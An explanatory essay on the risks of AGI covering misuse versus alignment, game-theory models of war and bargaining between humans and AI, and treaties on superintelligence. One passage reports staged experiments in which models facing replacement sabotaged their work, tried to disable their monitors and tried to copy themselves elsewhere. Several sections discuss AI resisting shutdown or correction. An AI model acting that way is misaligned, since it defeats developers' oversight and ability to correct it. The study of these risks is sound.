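Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that if many people or countries had aligned AGI, any one of them could try to subjugate the rest. As with the unilateralist's curse, the more of them there are, the greater the chance that at least one will try. Having rivals would make each attempt less likely to succeed, so they might keep each other in check, but that depends on the method. Rivals might be able to defeat an invasion but not to stop a disease that had already spread around the world.

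Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a similar problem with publishing powerful models for anyone to download. This lets more people misuse them, but it also prevents a few companies or governments from holding all the power.

They are more hopeful about laws and institutions, because many would make both takeover and misuse less likely. Governments could discourage racing, require outside experts to assess a system before its release, and make companies check who their customers are and pay for the harm their AI causes. None of these measures makes AI more obedient. They would have to be in place early, however, because a group that already controlled AGI might be stronger than the courts and police meant to restrain it.

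### Why the authors call it a trade-off

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the dilemma follows from the meaning of "alignment". Developers could align an AI system with one person, with a company or with everyone whose interests matter morally. A system aligned with everyone would have nobody outside the group to harm. But it would have to refuse many orders from individuals, so it would not be aligned in the narrow sense of doing what its user wants.

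Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power but too unreliable to help with a long and complicated plot. Alternatively, a partly aligned system could remain capable of a takeover and still help someone once to cause a catastrophe.

Alignment can also be static or dynamic. Suppose a general gives an AI system the goal of defending the country's borders, and a year later decides to invade a neighbour. A statically aligned system would keep its original goal and might refuse to help, while a dynamically aligned one would adopt the general's new goal. Static alignment makes some misuse harder, but it would also make it harder for the general to correct a mistaken goal.

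For these reasons, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that only evidence about particular methods can show how much alignment increases misuse. They think the evidence so far makes a trade-off plausible but admit that this is still speculative.

*Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, suggests abandoning the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Some cases fit both descriptions. An AI system secretly loyal to one executive would be aligned with that executive but misaligned from the company's point of view. But the distinction is useful for choosing remedies, because better alignment methods would not help the company if the executive decided how to apply them.

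### Which methods make misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry most about methods that give people precise control over an AI system's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. In constitutional AI, another AI model compares the answers instead. Companies use both methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless, but someone else could use them to instil very different goals. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI acknowledged that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of ideas such as honesty, can also make a model more or less honest.

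Corrigibility creates a similar problem. A corrigible system lets people change its goals or shut it down, which helps if its designers made a mistake. But a thief or dictator who gained control of the system could also change its goals.

Research on robustness is less likely to increase misuse than research on obedience. It is meant to keep a system's behaviour stable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, without determining what that behaviour should be. If it succeeded, users would find it harder to manipulate a system into breaking its rules, though a system with bad goals might also become harder to correct.

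Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also see promise in AI control, which tries to prevent AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned. Control may help less against misuse by the people in charge than against misuse by customers, because a ruler who could safely contain a misaligned system could also use it.

Developers could also limit a system's goals or have it rely on habits instead of planning. Such a system would have less reason to seek power and would be less useful for a complicated plot, but it would probably be less useful for legitimate work too. Companies competing for customers therefore have a reason to avoid these designs.

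### Refusal and the choice of values

Instead of making AI completely obedient, developers could build it to refuse harmful orders. Companies already train their models to do this, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that GPT-4 would refuse some requests even from its own designers. An AGI with the goal of resisting misuse might be very good at it because of its superior abilities. But its designers would have to decide what counted as misuse, and a system that refused every order it judged harmful might also refuse a necessary correction to its own goals.

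OpenAI tries to balance obedience and refusal in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, but should remain faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The foundational value is "faithfulness to human intent", and the other four are harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

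The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found OpenAI's absolute limits unchanged and its order of authority essentially the same. Under the spec, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that the user might regret it but should leave the decision to the user. The model should also support attempts to correct it or shut it down. The spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models do not yet fully reflect it.

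The models are therefore supposed to obey users within limits that OpenAI chooses. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) called human safety and human rights "paramount", but even governments that accept those words disagree about what human rights require.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. The company surveyed over 1,000 people, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and made some changes where they did not. This gave the public some influence, but OpenAI still decided what to change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opposes concentrating control of AI "in the hands of a few", yet the Model Spec's order of authority gives one company the final say over its models.

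Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's emphasis on rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. A system with good character might refuse a harmful order that no rule covered, but people would have to trust its judgment more.

Friederich goes further and recommends "symbiosis, not alignment" to liberal democracies. He envisions AI systems that would serve society as a whole for generations and resist capture by any individual, somewhat as a constitutional court is meant to. If this worked, it would protect people from a dictator who controlled AGI. But they would depend on the goodwill of a system that could overrule them, a danger much like the one alignment was supposed to remove.

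### A terrorist, a general and a head of government

The value of each safeguard depends on who is trying to misuse the system:

| Safeguard | Terrorist | General | Head of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Built-in refusal | Fairly strong | Partial | Weak if the government controls training |
| Approval by other officials | Does not apply | Strong | Strong only if they are independent |
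| Goals that are easy to correct | Helpful | Helpful | Possibly harmful |

A terrorist who rents access to a commercial AI model has no authority over its developer, which can restrict access and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Neither measure stops all misuse, but the terrorist usually cannot retrain the model, so better refusals and more robust behaviour would directly reduce the danger. They would help much less if the terrorist obtained a copy of the model.

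A general is an authorised user with legitimate reasons to ask for help with violence. An army would have little use for a system that never helped plan attacks, so the developer would have to let the system accept some requests from a general that it would refuse from a terrorist. The system would then need to distinguish lawful attacks from unlawful ones, perhaps using only information the general had supplied. Other people could provide a better check. Superiors could require a second officer to approve the most dangerous orders, and courts could examine the records afterwards.

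A head of government may control the officers who give approval and the agencies that decide who has access. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also warn that a malevolent government could force designers to change a system's goals. The refusals that stopped the terrorist would then end once the designers retrained the system. Making the system harder for users to manipulate would not prevent this, because the designers would be changing the system itself. Requiring a legislature and an independent court to consent to any such change would protect people only as long as the ruler could not replace the legislators and judges.

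Making an AI's goals easy to correct would help a company fix weaknesses that terrorists had exploited, and would help an army's leaders reverse a rogue general's orders. It would also help a ruler change a system that refused to attack citizens so that it obeyed. Developers might one day be able to prevent this by making some refusals impossible to change, but any mistakes in those refusals would also be permanent.

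## Whether people and AI systems could go to war

An AI system with goals of its own would have reason to resist people who tried to correct it or switch it off. But both sides, like rival states, could usually do better by making a deal than by fighting. The philosopher Simon Goldstein asks whether what keeps human enemies at peace would also keep the peace between people and AI systems.

### What would count as a war

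In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate what others will do and plan around it, and have roughly human-level power. He defines war as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict fought to achieve some goal.

AI systems could fight such a war without a government. A single system could act alone, or thousands of identical copies could act together. Systems with different goals might learn to cooperate step by step, first going on strike at the companies that use them, then pooling money for research, and eventually paying for a police force of their own. They might also start a civil war inside an existing country. Goldstein thinks a civil war would be most likely to succeed in a weak state, where it could create the first AI state.

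### Disagreement about who would win

Like two states, people and AI might fail to make a deal because they disagree about who would win a war. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and the winner would take the rest, a deal is impossible whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125%. For example, people who put their chance at 90% would insist on at least 72% of the resources, and an AI that put its own chance at 50% would insist on at least 40%.

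Goldstein expects people and AI to disagree more about who would win a war than human enemies usually do. Researchers measure AI with tests, but a score on a multiple-choice exam does little to predict the winner. AI systems also develop their strategies during training, so engineers cannot simply read a system's plans in its code. Generals can study a human enemy's earlier wars, but people and AI have never fought one. Generals also would not know how well their weapons would work against AI. A biological weapon, for example, cannot infect a data centre.

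Uncertainty would not prevent a deal if both sides were uncertain in the same way. But people and AI may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and both would have reasons to bluff. People who think of AI as a tool that will always obey may put their chance of victory at 100% and see no need to bargain.

Overconfidence is less dangerous if the war would be very destructive. If it would destroy half of everything, two sides that were each certain of victory would still gain nothing by rejecting an equal split. The danger is greatest when one side expects to win with little loss to itself. People might expect this if they thought they only had to cut the power, and an AI might expect it if it had a weapon that killed people but left data centres intact.

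### Sudden jumps in power

People may also fear that an AI system will break a deal once it is stronger. The same commitment problem could lead a state to attack a rival's AI project, but here the rising power would be the AI itself. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI to keep gaining strength: developers can make models more accurate by using more data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI may increasingly improve itself.

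Sudden gains in an AI system's power are more dangerous than steady ones. If the system became slightly stronger every year, it could compensate people each year for the little they were about to lose. But if it might become unbeatable next month, it might be unable to offer people enough today to prevent a war. People would also have little time to find allies or strengthen their defences.

Some compromises would change the balance of power. People might want a reliable off-switch, while the AI might want permission to improve itself. An AI that accepted the switch would be weaker in every later dispute, and people who allowed even limited self-improvement would face a stronger opponent.

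### Why a war might be hard to limit

Enemies at war often hold back. They may avoid bombing cities, or tacitly agree to fight only in a third country. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets 0 and its enemy gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks its enemy is more than 50% likely to show restraint too.

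The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies coordinate on such limits using focal points, which are obvious places to stop, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Focal points work best when both sides have something similar to protect. Each side spares the other's civilians partly because it wants its own spared.

An AI enemy might have no cities and no civilians, since any copy could join the fighting. Its data centres might be inside human cities, in which case people could not bomb them without killing their own citizens. Goldstein concludes that such a war could escalate towards total war even if both sides wanted to limit it.

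He may exaggerate the difference, because AI systems depend on data centres, power stations and chip factories, which have physical locations and take years to replace. The two sides could agree to spare power stations, for example, since both would need electricity. But an AI with copies hidden around the world would lose less from an attack than a city would from being bombed, so threats of retaliation might not restrain it much.

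### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein matches his remedies to these causes:

- Better tests, research into how AI systems work internally, and war games would help both sides predict who would win. So would AI that analyses information in a similar way to people.
- Limits on how fast AI improves, and a ban on AI improving itself, would prevent sudden shifts in power.
- Human-like design and a clear distinction between civilian and military AI would provide focal points. People could also give AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, or publish a list that matched each human city with a group of data centres.
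- AI systems could become citizens of existing democracies or have a democratic state of their own, because democracies almost never fight each other.

Better measurement and slower growth would be useful even if nobody had to negotiate with an AI. The other remedies are riskier. An AI state would give systems with conflicting goals a government and a base, which could undermine Goldstein's other suggestion of keeping AI systems different from each other so that they find it harder to join forces. The evidence about democracies comes entirely from human voters, who cannot copy themselves. If every copy of an AI system had a vote, one system could win an election by running enough copies.

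### The prisoner's dilemma between people and AI

Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that current law makes conflict more likely. An AI system is its owner's property, and a company that finds that its system has the wrong goals will want to retrain or replace it. The system could then no longer pursue those goals, so it has reason to resist. The government would probably help the company, which gives the system a reason to disable everyone who might intervene.

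In their model, people and AI choose between attacking and leaving each other alone. "Attack" here means an attempt to remove the other side's power permanently, including by switching an AI system off.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have got if neither had attacked. If the AI won, people would lose their power for good, which would be an existential catastrophe.

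Threats of punishment would not stop the AI from attacking, because it already expects people to shut it down. A law against deleting AI systems might work, but only for some payoffs. If people still made the AI work for them but treated it well enough to raise its payoff from 0 to 1,500, they would keep 3,500, and the AI would do better by obeying than by fighting for 1,000. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, giving the AI the 1,000 needed to keep it peaceful would leave people with 2,999, less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The AI would also have to trust people not to repeal the law.

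### Whether trade could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights. A contract not to start a war would be useless, because there might be no court left to enforce it after a war. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as trading a vaccine design for computing time.

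In the model, each side gains 3 from every trade. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a successful attack. Peace is then stable, but so is war, because a side that expects an attack should still attack. If a long period of trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade too. If the trade is worth 10,000, about 17% is enough.

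The result depends on the parties being very patient. Salib and Goldstein write that if the parties valued future gains less than present ones, they would generally just need more trades. But if each trade were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking. A 0.1% risk of the relationship collapsing before each trade would have the same effect. Larger trades would solve this problem, but the model also lets the gains from trade grow forever while fixing the gains from conquest at 5,000, even though a victorious AI could presumably keep building its economy too.

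Peace therefore depends on whether people would have anything to offer that the AI could not easily replace. Salib and Goldstein use the economic idea of comparative advantage to argue that they might. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might need only half an hour to do her own taxes, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300, because she could earn $500 in that half-hour. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers even if it could do the work better itself.

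This would not protect people if the AI's scarcest resource were something they needed to survive. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy might prefer to take the world's entire power supply and let people starve. They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace, including less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded. But an AI might be able to make people's labour worthless by copying itself, which none of those traders could do to their partners.

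Rights could also make an AI more dangerous by allowing it to get rich. Salib and Goldstein reply that war is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights would delay it. They admit that a later war against a stronger AI could be harder to win. The near-certainty comes from payoffs that they chose. If the chance of war without rights were only 20%, granting rights could raise it, because an AI could use its wealth to buy factories and political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AI systems to buy weapons or improve themselves without supervision, and would not give them rights to privacy or reproduction. They make no firm prediction about whether political rights would help.

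### Two players and one decision

The basic model treats humanity as one player, but a company would decide whether to shut down its AI, while everyone would share the risk of retaliation. Governments might also disagree. If the United States wanted to destroy a system, a rival government might shelter it in return for its services, and the war would then be partly between states. The model also treats AI as one player, which Salib and Goldstein defend by arguing that copies with identical goals could act together.

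The model also starts with a single decision to attack or not, although people and AI would probably have worked together for years by then. If each side relied on the other so much that attacking a peaceful opponent brought it only 2,500, both would prefer the 3,000 they each get from leaving the other alone. Peace would then be possible without any new rights, as long as each side trusted the other. It might not last, because the AI would have more to gain from attacking once robots could run the power stations. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs are possible and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

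### Whether attempts at control could start the war

Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI might see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. In Totschnig's view, Bostrom and other writers on AI risk have neglected this possibility and worried mainly that an AI would carry out its task in a harmful way that nobody expected. If people and an AI could each destroy the other, the result could be all-out war. Totschnig therefore thinks that the search for ways to control AI could cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

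There is some evidence that AI systems resist replacement. Salib and Goldstein describe experiments in which researchers told models that systems with different goals would replace them. Some models introduced subtle mistakes into their work, tried to disable the software that monitored them, or tried to copy themselves to another computer. The tests were staged, and the models had no real chance of escaping.

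But control is dangerous in this way only if the AI already has goals it wants to protect and enough power to fight for them. Monitoring a weak system carries little risk of war and may reveal bad goals while people can still correct them. Totschnig's warning applies best to a system that people can threaten but no longer reliably stop. Even then, giving up control would be safe only if the system had no other reason to attack.

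### When one side is too strong to bargain

The main objection to all these models is that a superintelligence would not need to bargain, just as people do not negotiate with ants before building a road. Goldstein accepts that models of war do not apply when one side is vastly stronger, and limits his argument to AI with roughly human-level power.

In the bargaining model, people's position gets worse as AI grows stronger. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that destroyed only 1% of resources, it could expect about 98% by fighting, so people could hope for at most 2% in a deal. In a much richer world, 2% might be enough for everyone to live well. But nothing would make the AI keep the agreement if it became stronger, and if it were certain to win without losses, it would have no reason to offer anything.

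At the other extreme, people can switch off a weak system. The models therefore apply from when people can no longer reliably stop an AI until it can defeat them with almost no losses and gains nothing from trading with them. Salib and Goldstein think this range is wide and could include some superintelligent systems. People might widen it with an emergency shutdown system that worked only some of the time, or one that could destroy the factories that make advanced chips. Either would increase an AI's losses even if it won, but would also be an obvious first target.

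AI could still pass through a wide range of power quickly. Suppose the range runs from a tenth of humanity's strength to ten times humanity's strength. If AI doubled in strength every year, it would take nearly seven years to cross the range. If it doubled every month, it would take less than seven months, and courts and legislatures could hardly introduce a new system of rights in that time.

The objection is therefore largely right about a mature superintelligence. War would be more likely earlier, when people still had a chance of winning and feared losing that chance. An AI that expected to become unbeatable would do best to cooperate and wait, and people might then lose without a war. But a system that expected its makers to replace it next year would lose its chance by waiting, so it might fight even with poor odds.

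### Superintelligent systems that serve rival states

Systems of similar strength could still fight each other. Salib and Goldstein note that if two hostile groups each built AI that faithfully served them, the AI systems would inherit the groups' conflict. Solving the alignment problem would not prevent such a war.

Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger argued in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2018) that a self-improving AI would tend to seek military power whatever its final goals were, because it would need weapons to defeat possible rivals or bargain with them. Even a benevolent system might therefore arm itself, and a war between two such systems could be a global catastrophe. The argument is most plausible when an AI has rivals that it cannot persuade or outgrow. Even then, arming openly might provoke a rival to attack.

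Advanced AI might be better than people at keeping promises. Human leaders can break a treaty, but an AI system might be able to bind itself and let another system verify this. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, models two such systems, Alice and Bob, competing for the same resource. Each first commits to a program that decides what to demand and what to do if the talks fail. Once each knows the other's program, they bargain. If Alice has committed to demanding 50% and Bob 70%, they cannot agree, and each does what its program prescribes, which may be to fight.

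Commitments can depend on what the other side does. For example, Alice could promise to accept half if Bob does the same. Such promises could also solve the problem that leads to preventive wars, since a system about to become much stronger could guarantee its rival a fair share.

The same ability would make threats more dangerous. A system that had irrevocably committed itself to fight for 70% could not back down, as Khrushchev did in 1962 when he saw how close war had come and withdrew his missiles from Cuba. The post describes how Alice might refuse to learn what Bob has committed to, to show him that he cannot influence her by making a high demand first. Bob might do the same, and both could then blindly commit to conflicting demands.

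A reader of the post suggested making such conflicts damaging but not fatal. Each system would destroy a little of what the other took, in proportion to how far its own share fell short of its demand. Two systems that both insisted on 51% would then end up with 47% each instead of fighting a war.

The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. Both assumptions are doubtful for rival states, which would struggle to prove what their military AI would do without revealing its secrets. The post mentions exchanging information through a server both sides trust, but states close to war would find it hard to agree on who should run it.

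## What agreements between states could achieve

States that fear a race, a preventive war or a misused superintelligence could try to agree on limits before anyone builds one. Writers have proposed a general peace treaty, a moratorium (a halt to the development of superintelligence), a single international project, an emergency convention and shared safety research. These would reduce different dangers:

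| Proposal | Dangers it could reduce | Dangers it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Universal peace treaty | War between states | Loss of control, terrorism |
| Moratorium | Racing, loss of control, preventive war over AI, domination by one state | Weaker nuclear deterrence and terrorism, where existing AI is enough |
| Joint monopoly | Racing, domination by one state | Loss of control by the joint project, misuse by whoever runs it |
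| Global convention | Depends on the treaties it produces | An intelligence explosion too fast for diplomats |
| Shared safety research | Loss of control | War and deliberate misuse |

### A universal peace treaty

In *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Carayannis and Draper (2022) argue that superintelligence would be an existential risk because it would emerge in a world where war is still normal. A state could use it to fight for world domination, or the system could do so on its own behalf. The first danger could lead to the second if politicians retrained a peaceful system to serve one country and then lost control of it.

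The proposed treaty would commit states not to fight each other and to take their complaints to the United Nations. An optional protocol would commit them to negotiate an end to civil wars. The treaty would take effect once 40 states had ratified it. A companion convention would ban cyberweapons and any weapon based on AGI or superintelligence.

Carayannis and Draper expect states to join a peace treaty for reasons explained by a theory called "conforming instrumentalism". The political scientist Giovanni Mantilla developed this theory from British and American archives on the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners, civilians and the wounded in war. He found that both governments ratified the conventions partly out of self-interest and partly to keep their standing among other states. American officials worried about the "court of public opinion", and British officials thought a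 civilised state should take the lead. If similar motives led states to join a peace treaty, each new member would signal peaceful intentions by joining, and its rivals would have less reason to attack its AI projects.

The comparison with the Geneva Conventions is weak because a state can treat prisoners well and still win a war, whereas the peace treaty would require it to give up war altogether. Germany, Italy and Japan all renounced war in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, and all three were fighting wars of conquest within about a decade. The UN Charter already forbids aggression. The treaty would also be weakest when it was most needed, because a state that gained a decisive strategic advantage from superintelligence would have little to fear from other countries' disapproval.

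A treaty might still help earlier, while states were roughly equal. In the racing model of Armstrong et al., halving the enmity between two teams can double the leader's level of safety. A treaty that made rivals somewhat less hostile could therefore make a race safer, even if nobody trusted it to prevent war.

Carayannis and Draper also hope the treaty would influence the superintelligence itself. They draw on Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. A superintelligence designed to serve that volition would see the treaty as evidence that humanity wanted peace, and might refuse if a government ordered it to attack. People could also invite the superintelligence to sign the treaty.

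This would work only if the system already cared what humanity wanted. Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence might recognise moral truths and still not act on them, and it might treat treaties the same way. Even a system that did care would know about every treaty that states had broken. Carayannis and Draper themselves see little hope for much of humanity if the system views the world purely as a struggle for power. The treaty could more credibly influence AI if developers trained their systems to obey it, though a government that controlled the developers could reverse the training.

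### A moratorium

A moratorium would restrict the technology itself. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a ban that would not be lifted without scientific agreement and strong public support. The physicist Anthony Aguirre had already argued against building superhuman general-purpose AI, and proposed starting with hard limits on the computing power that developers may use.

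If it held, a moratorium would remove states' reason to race or to attack a rival's project, and it would prevent anyone from losing control of a superintelligence. It would also postpone whatever good superintelligence might do, perhaps indefinitely, since scientists might never agree that it was safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues try to limit this loss in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft agreement would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications.

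Governments that are not yet convinced of the danger could begin with a smaller step than a moratorium. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a scenario called "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries first develop the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, and can impose a moratorium later if they decide they need one. This would let states that disagree about the risk prepare together, but the preparations would be useless if governments waited too long to use them.

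Countries that refuse to join are a harder problem. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has 191 members and probably limited the number of nuclear powers. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same. The world has survived these four failures so far, but a single failure might be enough to defeat a moratorium on superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* therefore compares a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange and concludes that states must treat it as a comparable threat. If that means bombing the project, the moratorium could cause the kind of war it was meant to prevent.

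### A joint monopoly

States could build superintelligence together and forbid anyone else to try, instead of banning it altogether. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a Multinational AGI Consortium and a global cap on computing power. William MacAskill's *An international project to develop AGI*, published by the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar proposal and includes a draft treaty in plain English.

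The model for such proposals is a 1946 American plan for atomic energy. Government advisers had concluded that inspectors could not reliably tell a peaceful national atomic programme from a military one. They proposed that an international authority control all the dangerous work, including uranium mining, so that any national mine would itself be a violation. Bernard Baruch presented a version of this to the United Nations in June and added penalties that no country could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. The plan failed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

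A monopoly would simplify AI inspection in the same way. If only one organisation could legally operate a very large data centre, inspectors who found another would know it was illegal without having to learn what it was doing. The organisation would also have no competitor pushing it to hurry. But the dispute over who should disarm first would return, because the United States would have to share its lead before it could be sure that China had no secret project, and China would have to accept inspections while the United States was still ahead.

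If a joint project succeeded, it would create another danger: the body controlling the only superintelligence might be able to overpower every government, and no outside power could correct it if it became tyrannical. Requiring several governments to approve important decisions would help only while they remained independent of each other and of the project's staff. The project could also lose control of its system, although it would have more time to prevent this than competitors in a race would.

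### A convention before the intelligence explosion

In a January 2026 note published by Forethought, MacAskill also proposed postponing most of these decisions. States would agree in advance on a threshold for the start of an intelligence explosion, and experts would decide when AI had crossed it, using tests of AI systems and data on investment and the economy. The United States would then pause its most advanced AI development for a month and host a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they also verifiably paused and did not steal American models.

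The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons of mass destruction, resources in space, and protecting democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. MacAskill expects the United States to have the final say, much as it wrote most of the UN Charter. He thinks a plan that gave other countries more power would be much less politically feasible.

The timing is meant to solve a bargaining problem. If the convention met too early, many leaders would not take the danger seriously. If it met too late, the United States might be powerful enough to ignore whatever it had signed. MacAskill wants the threshold set so that the convention meets while other countries can still threaten to withhold essential equipment, steal models or even retaliate with nuclear weapons.

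MacAskill considers the objection that the United States would press ahead instead of pausing. He replies that a pause would make theft, supply cuts and pre-emptive attack less likely. If the United States were six months ahead, it would lose at most a sixth of its lead in a one-month pause, and none if its rivals paused too. But a leader only three weeks ahead could lose first place. MacAskill also accepts that the plan would fail if the intelligence explosion took days or weeks, though he considers such a fast explosion very unlikely.

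A month is very little time for so many treaties. Negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of MacAskill's examples of success, took more than a decade. He hopes that AI will help the delegates and that a fixed plan will encourage governments to prepare drafts beforehand. A reader of the note warned that the experts might announce an intelligence explosion when none was happening, or wait for one while gradual dangers accumulated. The same reader suggested that doubt about an explosion might also help, because countries that did not expect one might promise more, thinking they would never have to keep their promises.

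### Sharing safety research

Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if more ambitious agreements fail. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, because the consequences would spread to other countries. A government that discovers how to prevent such a loss of control therefore has a reason to tell its rivals.

One precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that makes it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared information about these locks with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. The Soviet government also had reason to want the locks, since it did not want its officers to be able to start a war.

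If laboratories share their alignment results, one developer's success can help everyone. This reverses the logic of the unilateralist's curse, in which one careless developer can harm everyone. Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of solving the alignment problem in time. If they keep their results secret, the first to build superintelligence has only a 10% chance of knowing how to align it. If they share everything, that chance rises to about 65%, the probability that at least one of them has solved the problem.

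Most of the obstacles to a moratorium are much smaller for sharing safety research. No state has to inspect a rival's data centres or give up a lead, and a state that uses the research without contributing any still becomes safer. As a first step, Rendall and colleagues recommend bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety.

An alignment method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes the AI more useful to an army, whereas a lock on a bomb does not make the bomb more powerful. Governments might therefore keep their best methods secret. It would be safer for them to share tests that detect dangerous behaviour than training methods that improve performance. Even if alignment research succeeded completely, a ruler could still misuse an obedient system, and states could be more willing to race because racing would seem less dangerous.

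### Verification and the temptation to cheat

Any agreement that limits AI needs a way to detect violations. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about a ban on superintelligence because they expect that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and stay separate from the rest of the economy. They say verification has succeeded under these conditions in the past. Inspectors can count missiles, for example, without learning much about a country's factories.

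The AI industry of 2026 fits this description poorly. Companies use the same data centres to train commercial models and to pursue AGI, and the models they sell also help them develop better ones. Inspectors could still find large data centres and count their chips, but they might have to examine the software to know whether a project was legal. Companies would worry that such inspections could expose trade secrets, and governments would worry about military secrets.

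The longer a secret project takes, the less a state can expect to gain from cheating on an agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that a state values keeping the agreement at 10, secretly building superintelligence at 100 and getting caught at 0, and that inspectors have a 20% chance of discovering the project each month. If the project takes 12 months, they have a 93% chance of stopping it, so cheating is worth about 7 on average and the state does better to comply. If it takes three months, their chance falls to 49%, and cheating is worth about 51. An agreement would therefore have to keep states far enough from superintelligence that none could finish a secret project quickly.

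Better algorithms would gradually shrink that margin. If building a superintelligence took a million advanced chips today and the number halved every year, it would take about 1,000 chips after ten years and one after twenty. Rendall and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to bring superintelligence within reach of widely available hardware in the long run. A moratorium could slow this by restricting research, but ideas are much harder to police than chips. It might therefore provide years or decades for safety research rather than permanent protection.

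### Why a treaty between two powers does little against terrorists

The United States and China could greatly reduce the danger of a race between them on their own. Terrorists, however, would not sign a treaty between the two, and could work in a country outside it. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Most were probably far too small at the time to build a superintelligence, but cheaper computing would make small projects more dangerous.

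A treaty between the two powers would still help for a while, because if the leading developers all stopped, terrorists would have no superintelligence to steal or rent. But existing models can assist attackers, and states could not use a treaty to recall copies that people had downloaded.

Policing many small groups is harder than watching two governments, so an agreement against terrorism would have to commit every government to controlling what happens on its own territory. In 2004 the UN Security Council required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. A similar rule for AI could cover chip sales, model security and customer screening. It would depend on weak states complying as well as powerful ones, and if computing became cheap enough, enforcing it might require the kind of surveillance Bostrom describes.

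von Ingersleben-Seip and Mügge (2026), in *Global, selective, or both*, argue that different problems need agreements with different members. Their model is nuclear technology, where the NPT is almost universal but smaller groups of states control exports and intercept illegal shipments. For AI, the United States and China could limit their largest projects while a much wider group adopted rules against terrorism. Neither agreement would have to wait for the other.

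### Diplomacy in late 2026

No government had agreed to a moratorium or a joint monopoly by early December 2026. On November 23, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wanted independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that states needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He also warned that AI's military abilities were within reach of non-state armed groups.

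The Barbados summit showed that many countries want more from AI diplomacy than safety. Participants proposed regional pools of advanced chips so that poorer countries would have a basic level of computing power. Small pools need not conflict with a cap on the largest data centres, but a moratorium that seemed to reserve AI for rich countries would probably attract few members.

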